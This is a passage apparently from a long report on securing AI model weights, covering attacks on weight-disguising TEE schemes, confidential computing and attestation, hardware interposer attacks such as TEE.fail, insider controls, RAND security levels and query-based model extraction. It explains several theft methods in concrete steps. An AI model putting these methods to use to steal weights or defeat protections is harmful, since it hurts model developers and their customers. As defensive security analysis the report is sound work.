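|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| (6, 8) | 0.99 | 0.82 |

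He correctly concludes that the first released column belongs in second place and the second in first. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of rows. Unrelated columns of that length are usually almost at right angles, so the correct match stands out much more clearly than it does here.

Adding S barely changes the directions of the vectors because it alters so few numbers. L is a more serious obstacle because it can change the direction of every vector. But it shifts them only along a few secret directions, and an attacker who finds those directions can ignore them and compare the rest of each vector.

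Zhou and colleagues built on this with an attack called Collapse, which exploits the way schemes such as ArrowCloak change their secrets every few rounds. The changes are meant to stop anyone from studying one disguise for long, but they let Bob, who controls everything outside the TEE, record several disguised versions of the same layer and compare them.

The attacker first works out which columns correspond. He takes k columns from each of two versions and counts how many independent directions the 2k columns contain. If both groups come from the same k original columns, the count is k + 2r, where r is the number of secret directions in each version's mask. Every mismatch adds one. He can therefore swap columns until the count reaches its minimum, then test them one at a time to pair them up.

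Next, the attacker removes the low-rank masks. Within a pair of versions, the spans of one block of columns and another overlap only in the directions of the masks. Two pairs (four versions) give the attacker enough equations to subtract L.

He needs the public model only after this point. He matches each column to the public column closest in direction, as in the example, and estimates its original length from the public one. S has probably altered any entries that differ unusually from their public counterparts, so he replaces those entries with the public values. He then fine-tunes the result on labelled examples collected by querying the device, up to 1 per cent of the original training set. For MNLI, a set of 393,000 sentence pairs, that is about 3,900 examples.

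Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task, with these average results.

| Scheme | Secrets used | Accuracy of the copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | S | 90.5 |
| LoRO | L | 90.6 |
| TSQP | D | 90.5 |
| TransLinkGuard | Π | 90.6 |
| ArrowCloak | L, D and Π | 90.3 |
| All four combined | S, L, D and Π | 90.0 |
| White-box attacker | None | 91.1 |
| Black-box attacker | Weights not visible | 62.5 |

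Disguised weights used without unscrambling gave only about 40 per cent, well below what the black-box attacker got from the public model. This helps to explain why the designers trusted their schemes, but they wrongly assumed that the weights would also be uninformative to someone who knows the public base model. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the base model is a close approximation to the secret one, and the attacker only has to work out which part of it each released column resembles.

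The attacker must identify the base model. Zhou and colleagues assume he can do so with standard fingerprinting methods, and Cursor's failure to keep its use of Kimi quiet suggests that this is often possible. Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment once, on classification tasks with models of up to 1.54 billion parameters, and did not test models that write text. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the results, since they hardly vary between schemes.

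### ArrowCloak without queries

ArrowCloak was itself a response to this kind of attack. Its designers had broken several shuffling and scaling schemes by matching directions, so they added the secret column to change those directions. They also argued mathematically that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable and use as a basis for encryption.

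Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found two flaws in the argument that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as the Learning with Errors problem is to solve. ArrowCloak's designers needed to show that anyone who could break it could also solve Learning with Errors. They instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble that problem, which doesn't prove that ArrowCloak is hard to break, because an easy problem can be made to resemble a hard one. They also made an arithmetical mistake when they rounded each matrix to whole numbers separately, which left an extra scale factor on one side of the equation.

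Liu and colleagues also attacked ArrowCloak, since a flawed proof does not show that a scheme can be broken. ArrowCloak adds multiples of the same secret column throughout the matrix, so the released columns strongly share that column's direction. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, can find it. The attacker removes this direction, matches what remains to the public model, and then solves for the scaling and the mask. The attack requires no queries or task data.

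The attack restored at least 99.92 per cent of the columns to their correct positions. On three text and image classifiers, the rebuilt models gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54 per cent of test inputs. Refreshing the secrets more often therefore does not fix ArrowCloak's weakness, because it gives Collapse more versions to compare and this attack does not depend on comparing them.

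Using more secret columns helps. When the model was BERT-base, a language model, and the task had two possible answers, the copy's agreement with the original fell from 95.53 per cent with 64 secret columns to 48.05 per cent with 512. Liu and colleagues say this weakens the attack without eliminating the leak, since they still placed 99.98 per cent of the columns correctly. But a copy that agrees with the original less than half the time on such a task is useless to a thief.

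The computation required is a stronger reason to rule out a mask of rank 512. Many layers in BERT-base have 768 rows and 768 columns. Removing a mask of rank r from such a layer takes about 2r × 768 multiplications per input, compared with 768 × 768 for the layer itself. With r = 512, the TEE would do a third more arithmetic to remove the mask than to run the whole layer itself.

### Mixing the columns

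Zhou and colleagues propose a repair that changes the columns' directions with less computation. Each released column is a combination of two original ones. In the small example, the TEE might release (3, 4) + (2, 1) = (5, 5) and (3, 4) + 2 × (2, 1) = (7, 6), neither of which points in the same direction as an original column. A second secret matrix mixes the rows in the same way, and the TEE applies the inverse mixing to the inputs so that the results are still correct.

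Against this version, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.2 per cent, almost exactly the black-box level. Results again varied widely, from 0.78 to 1.31 times the black-box accuracy over nine combinations. The highest ratio was for the smaller of two Qwen models on a sentiment task, where the attacker reached 66.94 per cent and the black-box attacker 51.17, so the released weights may still have leaked some information there.

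The repair has about the same overhead as ArrowCloak, but both are slow in the team's prototype. One block of BERT-base took around 0.9 seconds, of which only about 5 milliseconds was GPU arithmetic. Nearly all the rest was spent moving data and on work inside the TEE. The prototype runs in Python, so a commercial version would presumably be much faster.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a more important limitation, which is that they reused the Collapse attack unchanged instead of designing one for the new disguise. They claim no general security for it. TransLinkGuard also looked as good as a black box until someone designed an attack to suit it. An attacker who knew about the mixing might search for the pair of public columns that best explains each released one. Mixing the rows should make this harder, though nobody has shown by how much. Zhou and colleagues themselves criticise an older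 scheme, GroupCover, because the public model may help an attacker guess which columns it has mixed.

### Models with no public base

Matching against a public model works only if there is one. A company that trains its own language model from scratch and ships it on phones faces a different threat, which *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, calls "foundational capability stealing". The thief wants to use the model's general abilities as a starting point for other tasks. The review credits the term to the designers of CoreGuard, a scheme meant to protect those abilities. TEESlice would not protect such a company, because the backbone it would leave on the GPU is the part worth stealing. Li and colleagues object to TEESlice on similar grounds.

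A disguise may fail here too, for a different reason. TransLinkGuard adds a random mask m to the numbers it sends to the GPU and afterwards subtracts the mask's effect, mW. Computing mW for a fresh mask each time would require bringing the whole weight matrix into the TEE. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, argue that practical versions therefore prepare a small set of masks in advance and combine them in random proportions. These combinations are not truly random, because with K prepared masks, every mask the TEE uses lies in the same K-dimensional subspace, which an attacker can work out by recording enough traffic.

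Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes this way, without any public model for comparison. They assumed the TEE worked perfectly. A vendor could avoid the flaw by using each mask only once, but would then have to supply a new mask, with its effect precomputed, for every step of every answer.

Bob's gain from an attack also depends on whether Alice fine-tuned a public model or trained her network from scratch. Zhang et al. and Zhou et al. scored their copies on the victim's own task, so they measured how well a thief can run the model without permission. Bob wants to use the model for a different task. If Alice's network is a lightly fine-tuned public model, he could download the same base himself, and her weights might give him little extra. He has much more reason to break the disguise if she trained the network from scratch.

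### Keeping the whole model inside

The alternative is to put the whole model in the TEE and make it run fast enough. *TZ-LLM* does this for language models on phones, using TrustZone. The two problems to solve were memory and access to the accelerator.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up about 8 GB even after its weights are rounded, and phones have at most 24 GB of memory. Reserving 8 GB permanently for the secure world would leave the user's apps short of memory. If the secure world took the memory only when needed, it would first have to free a contiguous block, load the encrypted weights and decrypt them. In a simple implementation, these steps and starting the software added 11.6 seconds. The main processor then took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt.

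TZ-LLM reduces the first delay by fetching and decrypting later layers while it computes earlier ones, which is possible because a network of this kind uses its layers in a fixed order. To address the second, it has the normal and secure worlds share the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for AI calculations. The ordinary driver, which has about 60,000 lines of code, stays in the normal world and schedules access to the chip. A driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world takes over the chip for each protected job. It locks the normal world out, waits for any earlier job to finish, and only then lets the chip read secure memory.

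How much this protection slows a model depends on what it is compared with. *TZ-LLM* reports that the first word of an answer arrived 5.2 to 28.3 per cent later than in an unprotected system that also loads its weights from storage, and that later words came 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model already loaded in memory, the first word took 2.5 to 3.7 times as long in chats with short prompts. The user's other apps slowed by up to 6.7 per cent while the model was starting.

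The team tested the system on a small development board. Using it on a phone would require changing only about 100 lines of the secure world's operating system, but normally the manufacturer controls that code, not the app developer. The design also relies on the security of that operating system and of the software that runs the model, so a serious flaw in either could expose the weights.

*TZ-LLM* excludes side-channel attacks from its threat model. An attacker in the normal world can see how much memory each part of the model takes and how long each job lasts, which may reveal the architecture but not the values of the weights. *TZ-LLM* also excludes physical attacks on memory, because TrustZone does not encrypt the data it stores there. This omission matters when the attacker owns the device, because Bob can take his camera apart and try a cold-boot attack like the one on the Raspberry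 Pi. If he uses only software and the secure world has no flaws he can exploit, he has only the camera's outputs to work with.

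## The malicious cloud administrator

If Alice runs her model on a server instead of selling it inside cameras, Bob can no longer take it apart, but the people who run the server can. A cloud administrator is anyone with privileged control of the machines that run a model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to protecting models on other people's servers, assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the protected hardware. This attacker may be an employee or a hacker who has broken in, since both have the same powers.

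*Non-transferable Pruning* assumes that the malicious administrator has a model's complete weights. This is right for an ordinary server but less certain when the server runs the model in a trusted execution environment. Whether the administrator can obtain the weights then depends largely on who the administrator works for.

### Three employers

A developer's staff often have legitimate access to the weights because they train, test and deploy the model. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers, including laptops, though they will probably confine them to data centres in future. Someone who copies the weights from a laptop doesn't have to get past the server's protections.

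A developer that rents its servers also depends on the cloud company's staff. It usually rents virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can share one physical machine. The cloud company runs the hypervisor, the program that creates the virtual machines and keeps them apart. Cohere's *Security Model*, which the AI developer wrote for its customers, describes the cloud provider as highly privileged and able to read anything in the host's memory unless the server uses confidential computing. Some cloud companies also run the model service itself, as Amazon does with Bedrock, so their staff also have access to the software that answers queries.

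The third administrator works for a customer that hosts the developer's model on site, often because the customer does not want its data to leave its premises. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as companies that use NVIDIA hardware to protect model weights in such installations. The administrator's employer may benefit directly from a copy of the model, like the firm in *Hermes Attack* that avoids a million-dollar annual licence fee.

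| | Developer's own staff | Staff of a rented cloud | Customer hosting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Control it inside the virtual machines | Control the host system and hypervisor underneath | Controls both |
| Keys to the stored weights | Control them, subject to company rules | Can reach them if the developer uses the cloud's own key service | Has none until the developer's key service sends one |
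| Network | Control the developer's virtual network | Control the cables, switches and outside connections | Controls all of it on site |
| Physical machine | Control it only if the developer owns the data centre | Control it, though few employees may enter | Owns it, and usually the building |

The table describes the powers of whole organisations, but a single employee may have only some of them. A technician at a cloud company may be able to enter the server room but have no password for the hypervisor, while a colleague with the password may have no physical access to the servers.

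### Watching and altering

Some administrators only observe, copying a disk, taking a snapshot of a virtual machine's memory or recording network traffic without changing the service. Others also alter the system, for instance by starting the model inside modified software, turning on a debugger or changing who may use a key.

Encryption can protect the weights from an administrator who only observes, because he cannot read the copies he obtains. It is not enough against an administrator who alters the system. He can start a virtual machine that looks like the developer's, wait for it to receive the decryption key, and have it save the weights to disk. The developer therefore also needs a way to check what software is running before handing over the key.

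Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example of an attack that requires no access to the server. An attacker takes over the developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud and finds the encrypted weights in a storage folder. The key is in Amazon's key service, whose policy doesn't allow this account to decrypt anything. But the account can edit that policy, so the attacker adds the account to the list of permitted users and requests the weights.

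### Following the weights through a server

A careful developer encrypts the weights in storage, which protects them from someone who steals a disk, and in transit to the server, which protects them from someone who taps the network. The server then decrypts them into its main memory and sends them over a PCIe connection to the GPU, which keeps them in its own memory while it answers queries. A large model may occupy several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's faster NVLink connection.

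On an ordinary server, an administrator can read any data once the server has decrypted it, so he has no reason to attack the encryption on the disk or the network. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) notes that host administrators can freely read the GPU's control registers and memory through windows that the PCIe connection provides for managing the device. An administrator can also read main memory from the hypervisor.

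Like Bob's camera, a server must hold the weights in usable form to compute with them. It can only restrict which part of the machine can read them.

### An isolated machine with an encrypted link

Confidential computing uses a server version of the secure hardware found in phones. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that this hardware separates the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. The cloud company runs the chip, and Intel, AMD or NVIDIA secures it.

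The first component is an isolated virtual machine, which Intel supports with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD with SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to main memory, using a key that the hypervisor never holds, and decrypts the data only inside the chip. The hypervisor can still start, pause or shut down the machine, but if it reads the machine's private memory, it gets encrypted data.

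The GPU then has to join the protected area, and here servers have an advantage over phones and desktop computers. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode a hardware firewall closes the PCIe windows. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading all 16 megabytes of an H100's register space from the host. In normal mode, 7.94 per cent of the fields returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode only 0.02 per cent (1,042 fields) did, and the host could no longer reach the protected part of the GPU's memory. The team could not tell what most of those fields were for, because NVIDIA does not document them.

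Next, the driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware inside the GPU agree on a shared secret and use it to derive keys for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine encrypts the weights and places them in a buffer that the host can see. The GPU collects the ciphertext and decrypts it in protected memory. Each message also has a tag that reveals tampering and a counter that reveals repeats, so an administrator who alters or resends a message causes an error.

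This encryption can have little effect on speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on the same Intel server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs. With protection, a model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four GPUs and about 3 per cent slower on eight. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower because the GPUs exchange much more data. Badly configured software ran 30 to 40 per cent slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only the effect on speed, without testing whether the protection works.

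### Attestation and the release of the key

Even with perfect isolation, an administrator could start his own software in the virtual machine and wait for the weights to arrive. Attestation is meant to prevent this. While the machine starts, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software being loaded. It puts the hash in a report and signs the report with a key that only a genuine chip should have. Anyone who knows the correct hash can then check remotely what the machine is running.

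The GPU produces its own report. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU at the factory, and a chain of five certificates connects this key to NVIDIA's root certificate. Gu and colleagues describe how the checking program verifies the chain, checks with NVIDIA for revoked certificates, and compares the report's 64 measurement records with NVIDIA's list of correct values. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), the GPU accepts programs only after this check succeeds.

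The weights have been on the server's disk all this time, still encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the virtual machine obtains the key to them:

1. The virtual machine creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and includes the public key in its signed report.
2. It sends the report to a key service, which checks the signature and the hash.
3. If both are right, the key service encrypts the model's key with the public key from the report and sends it back.
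4. The virtual machine uses its private key to recover the model's key, decrypts the weights, and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

Including the public key in the signed report ensures that only the machine that produced the report can use the key service's reply. Otherwise, an administrator could collect a genuine report from an honest machine, send it to the key service himself and receive the model's key.

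The developer can run the key service in three places. The cloud's own service is the easiest to use, but it puts the key within reach of the cloud's staff and of anyone who takes over the developer's account. A service on the developer's own machine avoids both problems, but the developer then has to write the software that checks reports, and a mistake in it could release the key to an impostor. The service can also run inside protected hardware, so that the key never leaves it in readable form. This is the strictest option and the hardest to build, partly because some protected virtual machines have no permanent storage for a key.

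### What the developer must still trust

The design stops the cloud company from reading the weights, but users still have to trust several other parties. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, says users must trust that AMD put no back door in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe and has written firmware without exploitable flaws. The encryption algorithms also have to be sound. NVIDIA's customers have to make similar assumptions about both NVIDIA and the maker of the main processor, because the GPU's confidential mode only works alongside Intel's or AMD's.

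Gu and colleagues examined the traffic between the two chips on an H100 and found some leaks. The system encrypted the contents of the driver's commands but left most of their metadata readable, so an administrator could follow the driver's activity. He might also repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing the metadata. The time a transfer took gave some indication of its size. None of this reveals the weights. But the team could not assess the data path used by CUDA, the software through which AI programs control the GPU, because NVIDIA keeps the relevant code secret. So although they found no way to read a model in transit, they could not rule one out.

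*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its memory or its NVLink traffic, and that the Blackwell generation encrypts both. An administrator would find the GPU's memory hard to tap because it sits in the same sealed package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues think an attempt to open the package would probably destroy it. NVLink traffic leaves the package, so Blackwell GPUs are a better choice for a model that needs more than one GPU.

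The developer also has to trust its own software. An attestation report shows which program the machine loaded, but a program with a bug that leaks the weights will still pass the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the developer and the cloud company both inspect the source code and then build the program separately, to confirm that the same code produces the same file. When someone finds a flaw, the key service must stop accepting the old version. Otherwise, an administrator can restart the flawed program, obtain the key with a genuine report, and exploit the flaw.

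An administrator who alters the system can also attack through the configuration data that the host gives a virtual machine when it starts. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that relies on this hardware, describes one such attack, called BadAML. Some of the configuration data consists of small programs that the virtual machine runs with access to its private memory, and a malicious host can supply harmful ones. The security firm Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. Attestation can detect it only if the attestation report includes a hash of this data and the checker knows the correct hash.

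### Attacks with physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private firm announced an attack on the main-processor side of this design, summarised in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory modules and their sockets and lets its owner watch the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Theirs cost less than $1,000, and they say a hobbyist could assemble it from second-hand parts.

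The interposer exploits the fact that server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. Someone who watches for long enough can learn from the repetitions without breaking the encryption directly. Intel's older technology for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte.

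HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, had already exploited this weakness to extract a model's weights by observing ciphertext. AMD has since added a feature to its Zen 5 processors that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. Chuang and colleagues bypassed this feature with a device that reads the memory connection directly, and they recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 server.

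Researchers obtained a key on which Intel's attestation depends from an Intel server with every update installed. Anyone with this key can sign a report for any machine, including one with no protection. The researchers could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI software without protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

Most of the team's examples come from blockchain services, but the attack could also expose a model's weights. The administrator would have to extract Intel's key only once to forge attestation reports. A key service that relies only on attestation would accept a forged report and send the model's key to an unprotected machine, where the administrator could read the weights.

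Two related attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier.

| Attack | Memory type | Processors affected |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation; AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC (Zen 5) |

The Intel entries come from Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), which covers more processors than Chuang and colleagues' summary names. The Ritual engineer puts the cost of WireTap's equipment at under $1,000 too, and estimates that obtaining a key took under 45 minutes, compared with about 15 for TEE.fail. These times presumably apply to people who have already prepared the equipment and practised.

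Intel does not dispute the result in its announcement, but repeats that the technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and adds that it plans no mitigation. Intel told the researchers that it could not repair the encryption with an update to existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also states that a repair requires hardware changes.

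NVIDIA's position is less clear. Two months before the announcement, Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper listed "protection against basic physical attacks" among the goals of confidential mode, giving interposers on PCIe and DDR memory as examples. It excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". Using a DDR memory device that a hobbyist can build for under $1,000 seems to count as a basic attack. But the memory belongs to the main processor, so NVIDIA cannot meet this goal unless Intel and AMD also protect against such attacks, which both have declined to do.

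Physical access is not always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) reported a software-only way to extract a root attestation secret from AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors.

### When the administrator owns the building

A vendor that excludes physical attacks relies on someone else to keep attackers away from the machine. In a large cloud this is a reasonable division of labour. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, and says that Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. An employee who wanted to use an interposer would have to bring it in, fit it to the right server and take the results out, probably with help. Confidential computing adds to this protection by preventing the far larger number of staff who can log in to a server remotely from reading its memory.

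The cloud company employs the people who protect its customers' models, so those protections may not stop the company itself. It is unlikely to steal a model deliberately, because doing so would risk its whole business. A greater worry is that a government could secretly order the company to cooperate, because no outsider would notice the theft.

The division of labour fails when a customer hosts a model on its own premises, because the person with the motive to copy the weights owns the server and the room it is in, and has no time limit. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's standards group, says in a passage quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic that confidential computing should make access to protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack". Current server processors do not meet that standard by themselves against an administrator who can save a million-dollar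 licence fee with $1,000 of equipment.

Attestation does not help because it does not verify the machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an operator can produce a valid report while secretly running the work on hardware in his own possession. The Ritual engineer gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines. Anyone can run this firmware on a suitable server at home and obtain an attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre.

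Several groups are trying to add the missing information. *Proof of Cloud* proposes that the checker match the processor's report with a second one signed by the cloud provider. Intel has published a scheme in which the owner of a data centre signs for each processor it controls, but had not released the tools when the engineer wrote. Microsoft and Amazon already include their own signatures in their attestations. A developer can also list the individual processors it knows to be in safe places and refuse keys to all others. *TEE Anchor* calls this kind of check an indirect but effective defence until better hardware arrives.

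These checks work well for a developer that rents from a large cloud and wants to confirm that its model is there. They don't help a developer that sends its model to a customer, because they would correctly report that the server is in the customer's building. NVIDIA now offers "confidential bare metal", in which the developer operates dedicated servers on someone else's site. The customer no longer controls the software but still has physical access to the hardware. Until processors resist interposers, the developer would have to guard the servers, ensure that nobody can open them unnoticed, or keep its most valuable models off customers' premises.

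### RAND's security levels

How much of this a developer needs depends on who might try to steal the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the American research institute RAND Corporation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to steal a model and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They used these estimates to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which gave the field a common scale.

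A developer at SL1 can withstand amateurs, at SL3 organised cybercriminals and insiders, at SL4 leading state-sponsored groups, and at SL5 the most capable states when they make the theft a priority. Defending against a malicious employee of the developer therefore requires SL3. Defending against an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service requires a higher level, because the service can supply equipment, money and outside help.

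According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's top two security levels require confidential computing hardware to include protection against physical attacks and to generate and store the key that encrypts the weights. This rules out using the cloud's key service or a service on the developer's ordinary machines. The program that handles the weights must be fixed in advance, audited and signed. At the top level, SL5, the developer should also employ experts to look for unknown flaws in every component.

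TEE.fail makes the first of these conditions hard to satisfy. To reach SL4 with the affected Intel and AMD servers, a developer would have to rely on the building for physical protection, because the manufacturers say the chips do not provide it. RAND recommended such hardware "when available", so it evidently did not assume that the hardware already existed.

For models with dangerous capabilities, Anthropic and Pattern Labs suggest that the developer might keep the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that even its own staff never have a readable copy. A less demanding alternative is to train on well-secured servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as an encrypted copy is ready. Both would make research harder, because scientists who study a model often need to examine its internals. When it announced the joint guide in *Confidential Inference via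 Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic said it was still researching and building confidential inference.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale from weights to the methods and know-how behind a model, and lists 44 ways to steal them. An insider can pass on some of these secrets in a short conversation, which encrypted servers can't prevent.

### Limits on staff and on outgoing data

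A developer's own employees need access to do their jobs, so the developer has to limit what each of them can do alone. Anthropic recommends two-person approval for all systems that develop, train or host advanced models. Under this rule, nobody has permanent access to the most important systems. An engineer who needs access asks a colleague to approve it for a limited time and gives a business reason. Anthropic says that this practice is already widespread at large technology companies and that small laboratories could adopt it too.

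The two-person approval rule stops an employee who acts alone, or an intruder who has stolen one person's password. Two employees can defeat it by working together, and one can defeat it by giving the approver a plausible false reason. The rule also works only where the developer controls the system that enforces it, so it doesn't stop a cloud technician from reading memory through the hypervisor.

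Cloud companies can restrict their own staff in similar ways. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that operators cannot log in to a customer's machine, and an outside security firm has reviewed the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that outsiders cannot easily verify such limits, and that operators may still be able to copy or reconfigure a machine through the cloud's administrative controls. The Ritual engineer adds that Nitro does not encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's systems do, so it does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

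The key service is a good place to set further limits, because every copy of the model must get its key from it. The developer can log each request and investigate any it does not recognise. For an especially sensitive model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights.

A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies a terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could send it out in about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes more than nine days, during which someone may notice it. The limit need not interfere with a chatbot, because at roughly four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second is enough for about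 300,000 tokens every second.

A cap on outbound data delays the theft of a model's weights, but a malicious administrator can shorten the delay. Rounding eight-bit weights to four bits halves the transfer time but makes the copied model somewhat less accurate. The administrator could also disguise the weights as ordinary model outputs or send them through several connections, so the cap has to apply to total outbound traffic. A service that sends out images or video needs a much higher cap, so the cap protects the weights less.

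The network cap also has to be on equipment that the thief does not control. This is usually the case when the thief is one of the developer's own researchers or a hacker who has taken over one server. But a cloud administrator can copy the data before it reaches the cap, and a customer who keeps the server in its own building can carry out the disk.

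## The extraction attacker who sees only answers

A developer that guards its servers well must still send answers to its customers, and a customer can use those answers to build a copy of the model. The extraction attacker in *Non-transferable Pruning* may also read signals from the hardware, as *Hermes Attack* does, but many extraction attackers have only black-box access. They can choose inputs and see outputs, which requires only an account.

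The attacker's loosest aim is a copy that matches the victim's accuracy on some task. A stricter aim is fidelity, which means the copy gives the same answers as the victim, including the wrong ones. Suppose the victim classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and the copy also gets 90 right but misclassifies ten different images. The two are equally accurate but agree on only 80 images. This copy would satisfy a rival who wants a product to sell, but someone who wants to rehearse attacks on the victim needs a copy that shares its mistakes. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits this distinction to Jagielski and colleagues (2020) and describes fidelity more strictly, as agreement even on inputs designed to cause errors.

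The strictest aim is functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the victim model for every possible input. Even this does not require identical weights, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer along with their connections rearranges the weights without changing the function the network computes.

### Training a surrogate on the answers

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, set out the usual procedure for language models. The attacker chooses B questions, sends them to the victim and collects the responses. He then trains a surrogate on the pairs of questions and responses. The basic loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

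L(θ) = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(rᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, rᵢ,<ₜ)

Here θ is the surrogate's weights, qᵢ is a question, rᵢ,ₜ is token t of the victim's response, and rᵢ,<ₜ is the tokens before it. The probability that the surrogate assigns to the victim's next token is p_θ. A token assigned a probability of 90 per cent adds 0.11 to the inner sum, while one assigned 1 per cent adds 4.61. Training therefore pushes the surrogate towards the responses the victim would produce.

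If the victim classifier returns probabilities, the attacker can train the surrogate to match all of them. The answer "cat 0.7, fox 0.3" is more useful than the label "cat" alone because it also indicates how fox-like the image is.

Liu and colleagues compared six attacks that vary this procedure. The simplest, SeqKD, picks questions from a fixed pool and uses the loss above. QEDKS starts with a few seed questions and generates follow-ups. SODA trains the surrogate to prefer the victim's responses to its own. GAD trains a second network to distinguish the victim's responses from the surrogate's and uses that network's output to improve the surrogate.

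All the attackers saw only text. The victim was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and each surrogate began as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The standard budget was 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues found that the attacks ranked differently depending on the measure, so the attack that produces the most capable surrogate may not produce the most faithful one.

A thousand answers are useful here because the surrogate is already a capable public model, free to download, and the victim's answers only have to adjust it. A thousand would be far too few to train a language model from scratch.

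### Solving for the weights

Some models are simple enough to copy exactly. A linear model multiplies each of its d input numbers by a weight and adds a bias:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

A linear model with d weights and a bias b has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all. The attacker first sends an input of all zeros, and the answer is b. He then sends d inputs that each have a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, and subtracts b from each answer to get the weight for that position.

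| Input | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | b = 4 |
| (1, 0) | 7 | w₁ = 7 − 4 = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | w₂ = 2 − 4 = −2 |

Other inputs work too, as long as they give independent equations. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would fail, because the attacker could predict the third answer from the first two.

The same method works on logistic regression, a common classifier that turns the linear result z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The attacker computes z = ln(p/(1 − p)) from each answer and solves the equations as before. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this kind of equation-solving against commercial prediction services. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes their work as the first formal treatment of the problem and notes that it also covered decision trees and shallow neural networks.

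A service can make this harder by returning only the label, which shows whether z is positive or negative but not its size. The attacker then has to search for inputs on the boundary between the two labels. He cannot learn the scale of the weights, because doubling the weights and the bias leaves every label unchanged, but he doesn't need the scale to reproduce the labels.

### What output scores reveal about a language model

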